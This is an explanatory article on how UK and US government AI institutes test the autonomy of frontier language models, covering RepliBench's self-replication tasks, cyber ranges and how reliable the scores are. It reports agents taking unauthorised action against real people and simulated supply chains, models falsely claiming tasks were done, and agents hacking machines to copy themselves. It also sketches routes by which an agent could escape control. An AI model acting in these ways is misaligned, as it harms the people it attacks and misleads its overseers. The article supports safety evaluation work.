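# How government AI institutes test the autonomy of frontier language models and report the results

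## Who tests frontier models for governments, and what they mean by autonomy

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies that test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. Nearly all of these are large language models, programs that take in and produce text. Both institutes test whether a model could help someone break into a computer network or make a weapon. They also test how much a model can do on a computer without a person directing each step. Testers usually call this autonomy, though officials also use the word in other ways. Neither institute licenses models or has the power to stop a release.

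### The two institutes and their names

The UK government founded AISI as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and announced it at the Bletchley Park AI summit. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) calls the release of ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity" in its ministerial foreword. According to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the institute's first task was to set up tests of new models before their launch, so that developers would not be "marking their own homework" on safety.

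On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the UK institute the AI Security Institute (AISI). The government paired the change with a new team on criminal misuse. Ten days later Kyle (2025) told the chair of the Commons science committee that the name better reflected a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", and included weapons, cyber-attacks and fraud among his examples. Those examples concern what people do with AI, but the institute also continued to work on what AI systems might do by themselves. That spring it published RepliBench, a set of tests of the abilities an AI system would need to copy itself without help (UK AISI, *Updates on AISI's work*). According to its government web page, *AI Security Institute*, AISI is now part of the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister.

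The American institute has had three names. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which NIST (2025) described as industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing commercial AI. Lutnick had already ruled out a regulatory role. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes him as saying in a speech that May, "we're not going to regulate it".

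NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives the institute's current name. The name changed after an executive order replaced "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" across the executive branch, as Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* explains. The new name therefore doesn't mean that the institute now deals only with machines cleverer than people. Its assessments from mid-2025 to the summer of 2026 carry the name CAISI.

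NIST's AI institute has a mandate to make voluntary agreements with developers and to lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. NIST tells it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" and gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. The mandate doesn't list autonomy separately, but the institute covers it through other work that NIST (2026) described in a March briefing: tests of software engineering, tests of whether an outsider can hijack an agent by planting instructions in material it processes, and research on how agents cheat in evaluations.

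### Access by agreement

Both institutes get unreleased models because developers agree to provide them. The American institute made its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. It added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that by then the institute had renegotiated the two older agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities and had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. AISI announced its own partnership with Microsoft the same day.

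The agreements give testers more than ordinary customers get. NIST's summary lists access to models before and after release, confidential sharing of results, and a waiver of the terms of service so that testers may try to break a model's safeguards. Developers also frequently supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, because testers learn little about whether a model can do a hacking task if it refuses to try. The results can be hard for outsiders to interpret, since the tested version may be more likely to carry out harmful requests than the one on sale, and much of what the testers learn stays between them and the developer. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had still not released it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September.

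Consent to testing can also lapse, as it did in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. It wanted to make sure that US systems were secure before partners received the models, according to the Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Kelly (2026) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was Anthropic's second refusal to submit a model in a month. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that Washington had reversed the request, and The Straits Times repeated the report in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). A day later the British government confirmed in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that AISI was evaluating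 the latest models.

The interruption lasted 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri's *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026). That is short, but long enough for a company to start selling a model that AISI has never seen. Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that the institute can no longer count on early access, because it has no legal power to compel it, and should build up other work, such as setting standards for private testing firms. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published that November by the parliamentary Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, instead lists the lack of statutory powers over model access as one of ten gaps in British AI safety policy. It adds that voluntary cooperation also does not guarantee that companies will disclose incidents, or that any action will follow when the institute's assessment differs from the company's.

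An institute doesn't need the developer's consent to test an open-weight model, because anyone can download its trained parameters. CAISI has assessed several such models from Chinese developers, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, both of which appear in NIST's list of CAISI news. But an institute that relies on the public download can't start testing until everyone else has the model too.

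Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that ten other countries have set up similar bodies. The institutes of Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Canada and Australia have published work on agents jointly with UK AISI and the European Commission, which includes the EU AI Office. In their shared exercise, which AISI announced in July 2025, Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and AISI led those on cybersecurity. The network behind the exercise has since issued a list of key practices and open questions in measurement. Australia's institute signed an agreement with AISI in May 2026 to work on good practice in evaluation and to share research.

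### How a model becomes an agent

By itself, a language model only produces text. Suppose the web server on a Linux machine has stopped responding. A chatbot can suggest what to try, and a person then types the commands, looks at the results and asks the next question. To make an agent, an engineer replaces that person with a program called a scaffold.

The scaffold sends the model a description of the fault and a list of tools, including a command line. The model replies with a command, such as one to display the server's error log. The scaffold runs the command, adds the output to the text so far and sends it all back to the model. If the log shows that another program is using the port (the numbered channel that the server needs), the model's next command may identify that program. Later commands may move the server to a free port and fetch a page to check that the repair worked. The loop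 continues until the model reaches a limit or signals that the job is finished. The model is the same one that answered as a chatbot. With a worse scaffold, such as one that can't edit files, it might fail the same job.

A run is one such attempt, from the first message to the end. The transcript is the complete record of a run, including every command and output. UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes evaluations that generate thousands of transcripts, many of them dozens of pages long. Models process text in tokens, short pieces that are often a word or part of a word. Testers usually set a token budget, the maximum number of tokens an agent may process before the scaffold stops it.

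A checkpoint is a saved version of a model. Developers save many during training, and later ones can behave differently. When an institute tests a model before release, the developer may still be changing it. In November 2025, for example, AISI published alignment tests of a pre-release checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model. Those results apply to that checkpoint, and whether they also hold for the released model depends on what Anthropic changed afterwards.

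### Three things that go by the name of autonomy

Officials' descriptions of agents mix several ideas. UK AISI defines an agent by how it works, as a language model that reasons through a problem, plans, uses tools and carries out tasks. The Cabinet Office defines agents by how little supervision they need, and in the same press release warns of "autonomous AI systems" that "evade human oversight". A test showing that an agent can work without supervision, which is convenient, does not show that it will evade supervision, which is dangerous.

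In the example of the broken web server, one meaning of autonomy is the agent's ability to find and repair the fault without a hint. Testers measure this ability with tasks of known difficulty, and most published figures on autonomy describe it. In December 2025, UK AISI reported that models could complete hour-long software tasks more than 40% of the time, up from less than 5% in late 2023.

Autonomy can also mean the freedom that users give a model. The owner of a server may approve every command before it runs, or may give the model the administrator's password and leave it unsupervised. Laboratory tests of the model can't measure this freedom, because it depends on the owner. Measuring it requires evidence about real use, which AISI has begun to collect by analyzing 177,000 tools for AI agents.

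Autonomy can also mean a tendency to act beyond instructions. Suppose the program occupying the port belongs to another team, and the owner has told the agent to leave other teams' programs alone. An agent that shuts the program down anyway gets the server working but breaks the rule. Testers measure this tendency by building situations in which an agent can overstep and counting how often it does. AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra this way in September 2026 and found that it carried out unsanctioned attacks on a simulated software supply chain more often than earlier OpenAI models.

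These three can vary separately. For example, a very capable agent may work under close supervision, and a weak one may have the administrator's password. But they also affect each other in ways that can mislead testers. An agent too weak to work out which program is using the port cannot shut that program down, so a weak agent's clean record is poor evidence of restraint. The same agent with better tools, or its successor, may behave quite differently.

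### The starting point in May 2024

UK AISI's first technical post, *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI*, appeared in May 2024 and covered five publicly available models, code-named Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. The institute's stated question about agents was whether models could take sequences of actions on their own "in ways that might be difficult for humans to control". It tested the narrower question of whether they could complete digital tasks, mostly in software engineering, without help.

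AISI sorted the tasks by how long it estimated an expert software engineer would need. Short tasks, such as fixing a problem on a Linux machine, would take less than an hour, while long ones, such as building a web application, could take more than four hours and up to 20. Most of the tasks came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, or from GAIA, a public set of problems for AI assistants. The agents had a command line, a Python interpreter and tools for editing files. They could use up to 300,000 tokens on a short task and 10 million on a long one. AISI ran each variant of a short task ten times and each variant of a long task five times.

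Purple and Blue completed between 20% and 40% of the short tasks, and Green completed less than 10%. No model completed a long task, although some reached the first milestones. The models often made small mistakes on short tasks, such as syntax errors. On long tasks, they started with good plans but then tested their work too little or left early mistakes uncorrected, and they sometimes treated a subtask as complete when it was not.

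The same post reports agents' results on hacking puzzles in which the solver must find a hidden string of text. AISI allowed three attempts at each puzzle and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. The best models solved more than half of 83 puzzles meant for high-school students but made almost no progress on most kinds of university-level puzzle.

These numbers are only a rough baseline, because the task times were estimates and the scaffold, though good, was not the best available. It scored 25% on GAIA, against 32% for the leader. A better scaffold might have raised the scores on short tasks, but it seems less likely to have done so on long ones, where the difficulty was noticing and fixing mistakes over many steps. AISI wrote that its work gave no assurance that a model was "safe" or "unsafe".

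By late 2026, the best agents can complete tasks as long as those every model failed in that first test. UK AISI reported in spring 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had become the second model to complete one of the institute's multi-step cyber-attack simulations. During a routine AISI cyber test the same year, agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

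## Choosing which autonomous abilities to test

AISI's first tests of agents grew out of a worry about whether people could control them, but the tests measured whether agents could finish software tasks. Testers have to assess this risk indirectly, because no institute can release a model onto the internet to see whether it escapes, and a test that only counted escapes would find none until it was too late for a warning to help. Instead, testers work out what an agent would have to do to cause the outcome they fear, and test those abilities one at a time.

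AISI's most detailed attempt at this is RepliBench, released in April 2025. The concern is autonomous replication, in which an AI system makes copies of itself that spread across the internet. The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* announcement describes possible harms ranging from an especially malignant spam bot to costly cyber-attacks. People would have to find and disable every copy to stop such a system.

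### Dividing replication into parts

AISI adapted fault tree analysis, a method from safety engineering, to break autonomous replication into parts. An engineer starts with a failure, such as a hospital losing power, and works out what would have to happen first. The mains supply and the backup generator would both have to fail. The generator could fail either because it had no fuel or because its starter battery was flat. The engineer continues until each branch ends in something she can check, such as the level in the fuel tank. AISI started with autonomous replication and continued until each branch ended in a task it could give an agent.

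It ended up with 20 evaluations, each a family of related tasks that vary in difficulty. (The announcement gives the number of individual tasks as 65 in one place and 86 in another.) The evaluations fall into four domains. The table gives an example from each, with the best score any model achieved in the third quarter of 2025, as reported in the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025.

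| Domain | What the agent must do | Example of a task | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtaining weights | Extract its own weights from a controlled environment | Copy a set of weights to another server despite security measures such as encryption | 80% |
| Obtaining resources | Get the money or computing power to run copies | Open an Amazon cloud account, including email and text-message checks | 84% |
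| Replicating onto compute | Get copies running on new machines | Set up copies across a network and see whether a copy can do the same | 46% |
| Persistence | Keep access to the machines and stay out of human control for long periods | Build a system for commanding a network of machines | 70% |

Anyone who has a model's weights (its trained parameters) and enough computing power can run it. The developer can switch the model off as long as the only copies of the weights are on its own machines, which is why the first domain matters.

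AISI runs the tasks in a sandbox, an isolated set of machines, and replaces outside services with imitations where possible. The agent deals with a simulated payment processor or cloud provider, receives simulated emails and text messages, and in some tasks tries to persuade simulated people to give it money. The simulations keep the agent from defrauding real people and let AISI repeat a task under the same conditions. But an imitation cloud provider has only the defences AISI thought to build, so it may lack some that a real one has, such as staff who investigate odd sign-ups. AISI therefore describes the tasks as simplified versions of the real actions.

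### What the models could do

AISI first ran RepliBench on seven frontier models, none of which could do every task. The best model scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and on 9 of the 20 when AISI used only the hardest versions. AISI gave the agent ten attempts and counted a success if any of them worked, so an agent that succeeds on only 7% of single attempts would pass about half the time. This is a sensible way to count for a dangerous ability, since one success may be enough, but a high score doesn't mean that the agent was reliable.

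The models did best where they had a well-defined interface. They could navigate cloud providers' websites, rent machines of the right size and handle cryptocurrency. They did badly at setting up robust copies from scratch and at getting weights past the more realistic defences. Every model failed the "know your customer" test, which imitates a bank's identity check and requires a selfie and a matching photograph of a fake identity card. Some models tried to draw the card with a basic graphics library. AISI expected scores on this test to rise substantially once models could use newer image generators, so one of the clearest barriers in April 2025 was partly due to the tools the models had.

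The *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks progress on 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models exceeded 60%. These percentages are averages over repeated attempts, so they are not comparable with the best-of-ten scores from April. AISI concluded that models were good at the early stages of replication, such as getting money and computing power, but struggled with the later ones. The domain scores fit that description only roughly. Replication, at 46%, is well below every other domain, but the best score for persistence is just ten points below that for obtaining weights.

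UK AISI does not appear to have published newer RepliBench scores, so the public figures are more than a year old. They probably understate what current models can do. In its cyber tests, models released in 2026 exceeded the trend it had drawn from earlier models.

### What failure and success prove

AISI infers from these tests that a model that can't do all the tasks probably can't replicate autonomously. It doesn't infer the reverse, because a model that can do each task separately still might not be able to combine them. Safety researchers call the first inference an inability argument. A developer can use it in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use.

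RepliBench's simplifications strengthen the case that an agent that fails its tasks can't replicate itself. An agent that fails against an imitation bank would probably fail against a real one too, though success against the imitation is weaker evidence of real ability. But failure supports this conclusion only if replication really requires the failed task and the agent failed because it couldn't do it.

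Passing the identity check may not be a required task. AISI thought the check would keep agents out of the ordinary financial system unless people helped them. But people might help them, and an agent that uses only cryptocurrency may never face a bank's check. Failing the check therefore doesn't show that an agent can't get money.

An agent may not even need to obtain a model's weights to copy itself. *Personality self-replicators*, a 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, considers agents built with OpenClaw, an open-source framework that sends its requests to whichever language model the user chooses. A few text files, about 50 kilobytes in all, distinguish one of these agents from another. If a user told her agent to copy itself, it could rent a server with her account, install the framework, copy the text files across and start the program. Neither agent would need access to the weights,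 because both could send their requests to the same commercial model over the internet. The files are less than a millionth of the size of a large model's weights, and uploading them takes about a second.

Such a copy is weaker than a copy of the model itself because the company that runs the model could cut it off, although the agent might then switch to another company's model or to an open-weight one. RepliBench covers this case under the label "API only" (an API is the connection through which a program uses a company's model). AISI scores each domain separately, so a reader interested in these agents can ignore the scores for weights and look at those for resources and persistence. Open-weight models are another exception, since an agent built on one can download another copy.

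Whether a part is necessary therefore depends on the outcome the tester put at the top of the tree. A closed model needs its weights to escape from its developer, but an agent can spread out of anyone's control without them. A tester who reports that a model failed to obtain its weights should state which of these outcomes the failure is evidence against.

AISI also saw models fail for reasons other than inability. Some claimed to have completed a task without having taken any action. Some noticed that the environment was simulated and refused to go on, and others skipped important subtasks that seemed ethically dubious. Some handed in incomplete work or stopped early, although the instructions told them not to. These behaviours lower the score but aren't good evidence that the model lacks the skill. A refusal may be welcome in a product, but a tester who records it as inability will be wrong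 as soon as somebody removes the safeguards or rewords the request. The tester therefore has to read the failed runs to separate those in which the model tried and failed from those in which it never really tried.

Agents can also fail because the tester didn't bring out their full abilities. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* warns that it may underestimate what models can do, because AISI often can't retrain them for a task, doesn't give them as much computing power as they could use, and doesn't always build a scaffold to suit them. An inability argument is about what a model could do when used by skilled people, so its strength depends on how hard testers tried to make the model succeed.

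Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies, including RepliBench, in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. Three of them scored each study separately and settled differences by majority vote. They judged that RepliBench measures what it is meant to measure reasonably well, but advised caution about whether it covers everything replication involves and whether its results carry over to the real world. The other replication study in the review, by Pan and colleagues (2025), used fewer, more integrated scenarios and found that models could replicate. Uuk and colleagues contrasted this result with RepliBench, which they counted as evidence that models could not, and called the evidence as a whole "speculative".

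The review counted RepliBench as evidence against autonomous replication because the models of April 2025 fell short, but the scores of later models weaken that evidence. The doubts about realism still apply. No study in the review got the top mark for how well its results carry over to the real world, and Uuk and colleagues suspect that no responsible study of the most dangerous abilities could.

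### Why the scores do not multiply

Multiplying the scores for the four stages produces a number that means very little. With the best scores from the third quarter of 2025, 0.80 × 0.84 × 0.46 × 0.70 comes to 0.22, which would suggest that the best model could replicate itself about one time in five. One problem is that the four scores may belong to different models.

Multiplying the four scores assumes that success at one stage doesn't change the chance of success at the next. If an agent made 100 runs through the whole chain, it would pass the replication stage in 46 of them, and if those 46 runs also passed every other stage, all 46 would complete the chain. But the failures could instead be spread across the runs. There would be 20 failures at the weights stage, 16 at resources, 54 at replication and 30 at persistence, for a total of 120, which is enough for every run to fail at least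 once. The four scores are therefore compatible with any chance of completing the chain from zero to 46%.

Each score is also an average over several tasks. An agent that scores 46% for replication might succeed about half the time at every task in that domain, or it might always succeed at some tasks and never at the rest. If real replication requires a task the agent never completes, the agent can't replicate.

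Real conditions differ from the test in ways that can raise or lower the estimated chance of completing the whole chain. An agent on the internet can often try again. If it had three independent tries at the replication stage, its chance of passing that stage would rise from 46% to 84%, and the estimate for the whole chain would rise from 22% to about 40%. But the agent might also get caught. If each of the four stages carried a one-in-five risk of discovery, the 22% would fall to about 9%. RepliBench provides little evidence about that risk because it scores tasks separately, while an agent in the wild would have to do everything in sequence without anyone noticing.

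Whether copies would spread depends on how many attempts each one makes, as well as on its chance of completing the chain. Suppose that chance really were 22%. If each copy made one attempt before someone shut it down, a hundred copies would leave about 22 successors, those would leave about five, and the population would soon die out. If each copy made ten attempts, a hundred copies would leave about 220 successors, and the population would grow.

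The alternative is to test the whole chain. Palisade Research did this on test machines in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026). An agent broke into a machine, copied its own weights there and started a working replica, which could then break into another machine and do the same. The researchers also tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, giving it the weights of an open model, Qwen, to install instead of its own. It broke in and installed them 81% of the time.

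The test with Opus 4.6 gives stronger evidence about a connected sequence than any set of separate scores. It still leaves out part of AISI's tree, because the model did not have to get its own weights out of Anthropic. An institute that wants to know where a model gets stuck also needs the separate tests, since if an agent fails a whole chain at the first stage, the institute learns nothing about the other stages.

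### Broader skills as an early warning

RepliBench starts from one particular danger, but AISI also tests skills that many dangers have in common. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* sorts AISI's autonomy tasks into three risk areas: simplified self-replication; simplified AI research and development, where the fear is that AI could dramatically speed up AI development; and "precursors", skills that come before hazardous ones.

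The best-known result in the same report is that success at well-defined software tasks of an hour or more rose from under 5% in late 2023 to over 40% by mid-2025. Scores on such tasks start to move early. On a suite made up only of very hard, dangerous tasks, one model after another may score zero before scores suddenly jump. Including tasks of many lengths lets testers see models improve long before they could do anything alarming.

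The drawback is a looser connection with the danger. Writing software for an hour without help doesn't show that an agent can hide from a cloud provider's staff. Uuk and colleagues make a similar objection to METR's studies of this kind. These show that agents can work alone on programming and other technical tasks, but they don't test whether the skill carries over to dangerous work, which may be fundamentally different.

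Broad tasks can still help show that a model lacks a dangerous ability. A model that almost always fails at an hour of ordinary software work is unlikely to maintain a network of its own copies for a week. This was a fair reason not to worry in late 2023, but it is a poor one when a model succeeds 40% of the time, and testers then have to use narrower tasks to find something the model can't do. An institute probably needs broad tasks to measure how fast models are improving and narrow ones to assess a particular danger.

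### How much autonomy people give to agents

To learn how much people let AI agents do, AISI has studied the tools that developers publish for these agents. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) covers 177,436 tools published between November 2024 and February 2026. All of them use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to other software. Developers bundle the tools into packages called MCP servers, which anyone can download.

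Stein used a language model to sort the tools into three groups, following a scheme from CAISI. Perception tools let an agent read data, reasoning tools help it analyse the data, and action tools let it change something, for example by editing a file or sending an email. Human checkers agreed with the model's choice 81% of the time. Action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads over the 16 months. (The UK AI Security Institute's summary, *How are AI Agents used?*, puts the starting share at 24%.) General-purpose tools, such as those that let an agent control a web browser, rose from 41% to 50%.

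Downloads are only a rough guide to use. A download shows that someone installed a server, and Stein had to assume that each installation meant one use of every tool in it. Download figures were available for only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers. On one of the two registries that supplied the figures, 13 servers accounted for 79% of downloads, so misclassifying a few popular servers could shift the trend. Stein thinks the data may mostly show what developers are trying out.

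A more basic problem, which Stein acknowledges, is that an agent's tools determine only its "action space", the set of things it could do, while its autonomy depends on how its owner has configured it. An owner who approves each command and one who has switched off the permission checks look identical in Stein's data. A survey that Stein cites, *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), gives more direct evidence about permissions. It found that 68% of those deploying agents typically allowed them at most ten steps before a person intervened.

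For finance, AISI went further and graded more than 1,000 public MCP servers by the autonomy that they would give an agent:

- Level 1: reading a trusted source, such as stock prices.
- Level 2: reading and analysing without restriction, as in research for a report on a merger.
- Level 3: enabling transactions, for example by managing authorisation.
- Level 4: carrying out transactions within limits, such as cryptocurrency transfers.
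- Level 5: acting without restriction, as when an agent controls a whole computer.

Levels 4 and 5 made up a growing share of the servers published between December 2024 and July 2025, with the sharpest rise in the final month. AISI counted new servers whether or not anyone used them, and did not check that they could do what their publishers claimed.

Stein's later study uses a separate scale for payments, from 0 for a server with no payment function to 4 for one that makes payments directly. A server that lets an agent operate a computer's mouse and keyboard is the standard example of level 5 on the finance scale, but it scores 0 on the payment scale because it wasn't designed for payments, even though an agent could use it to log in to a bank. Stein reports that the number of servers that can execute payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, but this count leaves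 out some of the most powerful tools for that reason.

An inability argument can also fail because of the permissions people give an agent. An agent that can't pass an identity check doesn't need to if its owner has given it a credit card number or left a browser logged in to a payment account. *Personality self-replicators* mentions both as ways for an agent to pay for a server. Similarly, an agent that couldn't persuade anyone to give it access to a cloud account may already have the password to one. When an institute reports that a model can't obtain resources, it has usually tested an agent that starts with nothing, whereas many agents in use today start with much more.

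## Building tasks and timing human experts

An agent's starting conditions also matter in tests of hacking. AISI's cyber ranges are simulated company networks, and the agent usually starts inside one, as if somebody had already broken in. Its narrow cyber tasks give the agent one self-contained system with a weakness to find. AISI takes most of its recent figures on autonomy from these two kinds of test. Hacking suits such tests because a program can check whether an attack worked and there are many human professionals to compare a model with.

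### The narrow cyber suite

Each narrow task is a capture-the-flag challenge, a type of puzzle AISI already used in 2024, in which the agent must find a hidden string called the flag. Nobody has to grade the agent's work because it either finds the flag or doesn't. The tasks cover reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), attacks on websites, cryptography, and finding and exploiting software flaws.

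AISI sorts the tasks into four tiers by how much experience a person would typically need to solve them. The full suite had 96 tasks in July 2026, when the institute used 70 of them to compare new models with older ones in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

| Tier | Experience a person would typically need | Tasks among the 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | A technical background but little cybersecurity, as a data analyst might have | 18 |
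| Apprentice | About 1 to 3 years in cybersecurity | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | More than 10 years | 8 |

The labels for experience levels have shifted a little. In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute described apprentice level as less than one year of experience, and reported that models completed apprentice tasks half the time, up from just over 10% in early 2024. The tasks may be much the same, but comparing scores on the same tasks across the two publications is more reliable than comparing tiers by name.

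Readers can also infer too much from the labels. A model that solves an expert task has done one thing that people usually need ten years to learn. Someone with ten years in the job can also do a great deal that the suite doesn't test, such as judging which of a company's many weaknesses to fix first.

No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Soon afterwards, AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on a suite of 95 tasks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports expert-tier results of 71.4% for GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7.

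Those four percentages are consistent with 21 tasks attempted five times each, or 105 runs per model. If AISI ran the tests that way, GPT-5.5 beat Mythos Preview by three runs, and Mythos Preview beat GPT-5.4 by 17. The three-run lead means very little, because Mythos Preview's own score differs by more than that between AISI's two evaluations (73% and 68.6%). The 17-run lead is much less likely to be due to chance.

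An average score can rise because a model solves new tasks or because it solves the old ones more consistently. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) separated these two effects in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They gave ten models five attempts at each of 71 AISI capture-the-flag tasks, and counted a task as within a model's reach only if the model solved it at least twice, so a single lucky success didn't count. Newer models had more tasks within reach and solved those tasks more reliably, and both gains were larger on harder tasks.

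### How a task gets its human time

Each narrow task also has a human time, the time a cybersecurity expert would need to complete it. AISI uses these times to calculate a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete with a stated probability. For its December 2025 figures, AISI used experts' estimates of the human times. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by spring 2026 the institute had timed people on over a third of the tasks and still relied on estimates for the rest.

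Overestimating how long a task takes a person makes a model that solves it seem more capable than it is. If experts estimate eight hours for a task that a skilled person would finish in four, a model that solves it will appear able to do twice as much by itself as it can. Underestimating has the opposite effect. Neither error changes the model's success rate, only how much work each success is taken to represent.

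If every time estimate were twice the true time, every model's time horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the measured growth rate would still be correct. The growth rate would be wrong if the percentage error varied with task length. Suppose the estimates are right for one-hour tasks, but tasks rated at eight hours really take four. Models that progress from the one-hour tasks to the longer ones will seem to have doubled their time horizon three times when they have doubled it twice.

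Timing people removes the guesswork but introduces other errors. AISI acknowledges that different experts could have been faster or slower than those it timed. A specialist in attacking websites may be slow at reverse engineering, so the result depends partly on who gets which task. Testers also have to decide how to treat attempts that people abandon. If they leave these out, hard tasks will look shorter than they are, because only the quicker experts count. AISI still considers human timings a more objective measure of difficulty than the alternatives, and this seems right, since a timing records how long someone actually worked.

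The evidence is thinnest for the long tasks. Only six tasks in the narrow suite take eight hours or more, the longest taking 12, and AISI has few human timings for them. Each timing takes an expert at least a working day. With so few timings, one unusually quick person can make a task look much shorter than it is for most experts. Six tasks are also a small sample of everything an expert might spend a day on, so AISI's figures will be too high or too low if these six happen to be unusually easy or hard for language models.

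The six tasks have also become too easy. Mythos Preview solved every one on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth once AISI lifted its usual token limit. The suite therefore can't show where either model would start to fail, or whether either could complete a 40-hour task.

GPT-5.5 still failed more than a quarter of its runs on the expert tier. If both results come from the same set of tasks, most of those failures must have been on tasks that take a person less than eight hours. Human time is thus only a rough guide to how hard a task will be for a model. AISI makes the same point, noting that models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly and have little trouble with others that people find hard.

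### From single tasks to whole networks

A narrow task ends when the agent finds one flag, but a real intruder has to get past a series of obstacles and remember what they learned along the way. AISI's cyber ranges are meant to test whether an agent can do this. *Cyber Ranges for AI*, by the American security company SpecterOps, includes AISI's thanks to the company for designing and building them.

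The Last Ones range simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines in four sections. The agent has to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. The designers built in a route of 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the whole route. A second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system. The agent has to get through ordinary office computer systems before it reaches the industrial equipment.

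Small failure rates compound over a long chain of steps. An agent that completed each of 32 steps 95% of the time, with no retries, would finish the whole chain in only about one run in five. In practice agents can retry a step, so their success depends heavily on whether they notice that something has gone wrong. Failing to notice was the main weakness AISI saw in the agents of 2024.

The open-weight model GLM-5.2's results show that ranges test something narrow tasks miss. It scored about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on the narrow suite. On the range The Last Ones, it matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, getting only about as far as the older Opus 4.5. AISI notes that step counts can't explain such a stall. The model may have lacked the hacking skill for the next step or been unable to sustain a long plan. AISI also gives the range comparison less weight because it has far fewer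 ranges than narrow tasks.

### Results on the first two ranges

| Model | AISI published | The Last Ones, complete runs | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 of 10 | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | Not completed |
| GPT-5.5 | Spring 2026 | 2 of 10, later given as 3 of 10 | Not completed |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | By mid-May 2026 | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

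AISI also publishes the average number of steps completed, which shows progress among models that never finish. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 of the 32 steps and the first Mythos checkpoint averaged 22. But individual runs can differ widely from the average. Three of the ten Mythos runs completed all 32 steps, so the other seven must have averaged about 18, not far above Opus 4.6. The steps also differ in difficulty, so completing 22 of them does not necessarily mean completing two-thirds of the work.

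A model can also fail a range before it reaches the part that tests the relevant skill. The first Mythos checkpoint failed Cooling Tower, a test of attacks on industrial systems, but AISI explains that it got stuck in the office part of the network. The failure therefore gave almost no information about its skill with industrial equipment.

AISI tested two checkpoints of Mythos that had the same product name. It tested the first around the time of the model's announcement in April, then received a newer one that completed The Last Ones twice as often and was the first model to complete Cooling Tower. With only ten runs each, a gap of three or more successes on The Last Ones would appear about a quarter of the time even if the checkpoints were equally good. The new success on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely. AISI concluded that later versions of the same model can change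 its estimate of the frontier without a new release.

"The Mythos result" is ambiguous because AISI tested two checkpoints of the model. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, Anthropic also gave the newer checkpoint to its partners. A security officer at one of those companies who relied on AISI's first figures would have underestimated the model her company had. McFadyen and colleagues avoid this problem by stating that AISI had tested two checkpoints and that theirs was the newer one. Every published result should state which checkpoint was tested and whether there were others.

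### What an undefended range leaves out

The Last Ones and Cooling Tower are easier than most real targets. The networks are small, contain deliberate weaknesses and have no staff watching for intruders or software to stop them. The agent starts with access that a real attacker would first have to obtain, and it is not penalised for setting off alarms. Success on these networks is therefore little evidence of how an agent would do against a defended one.

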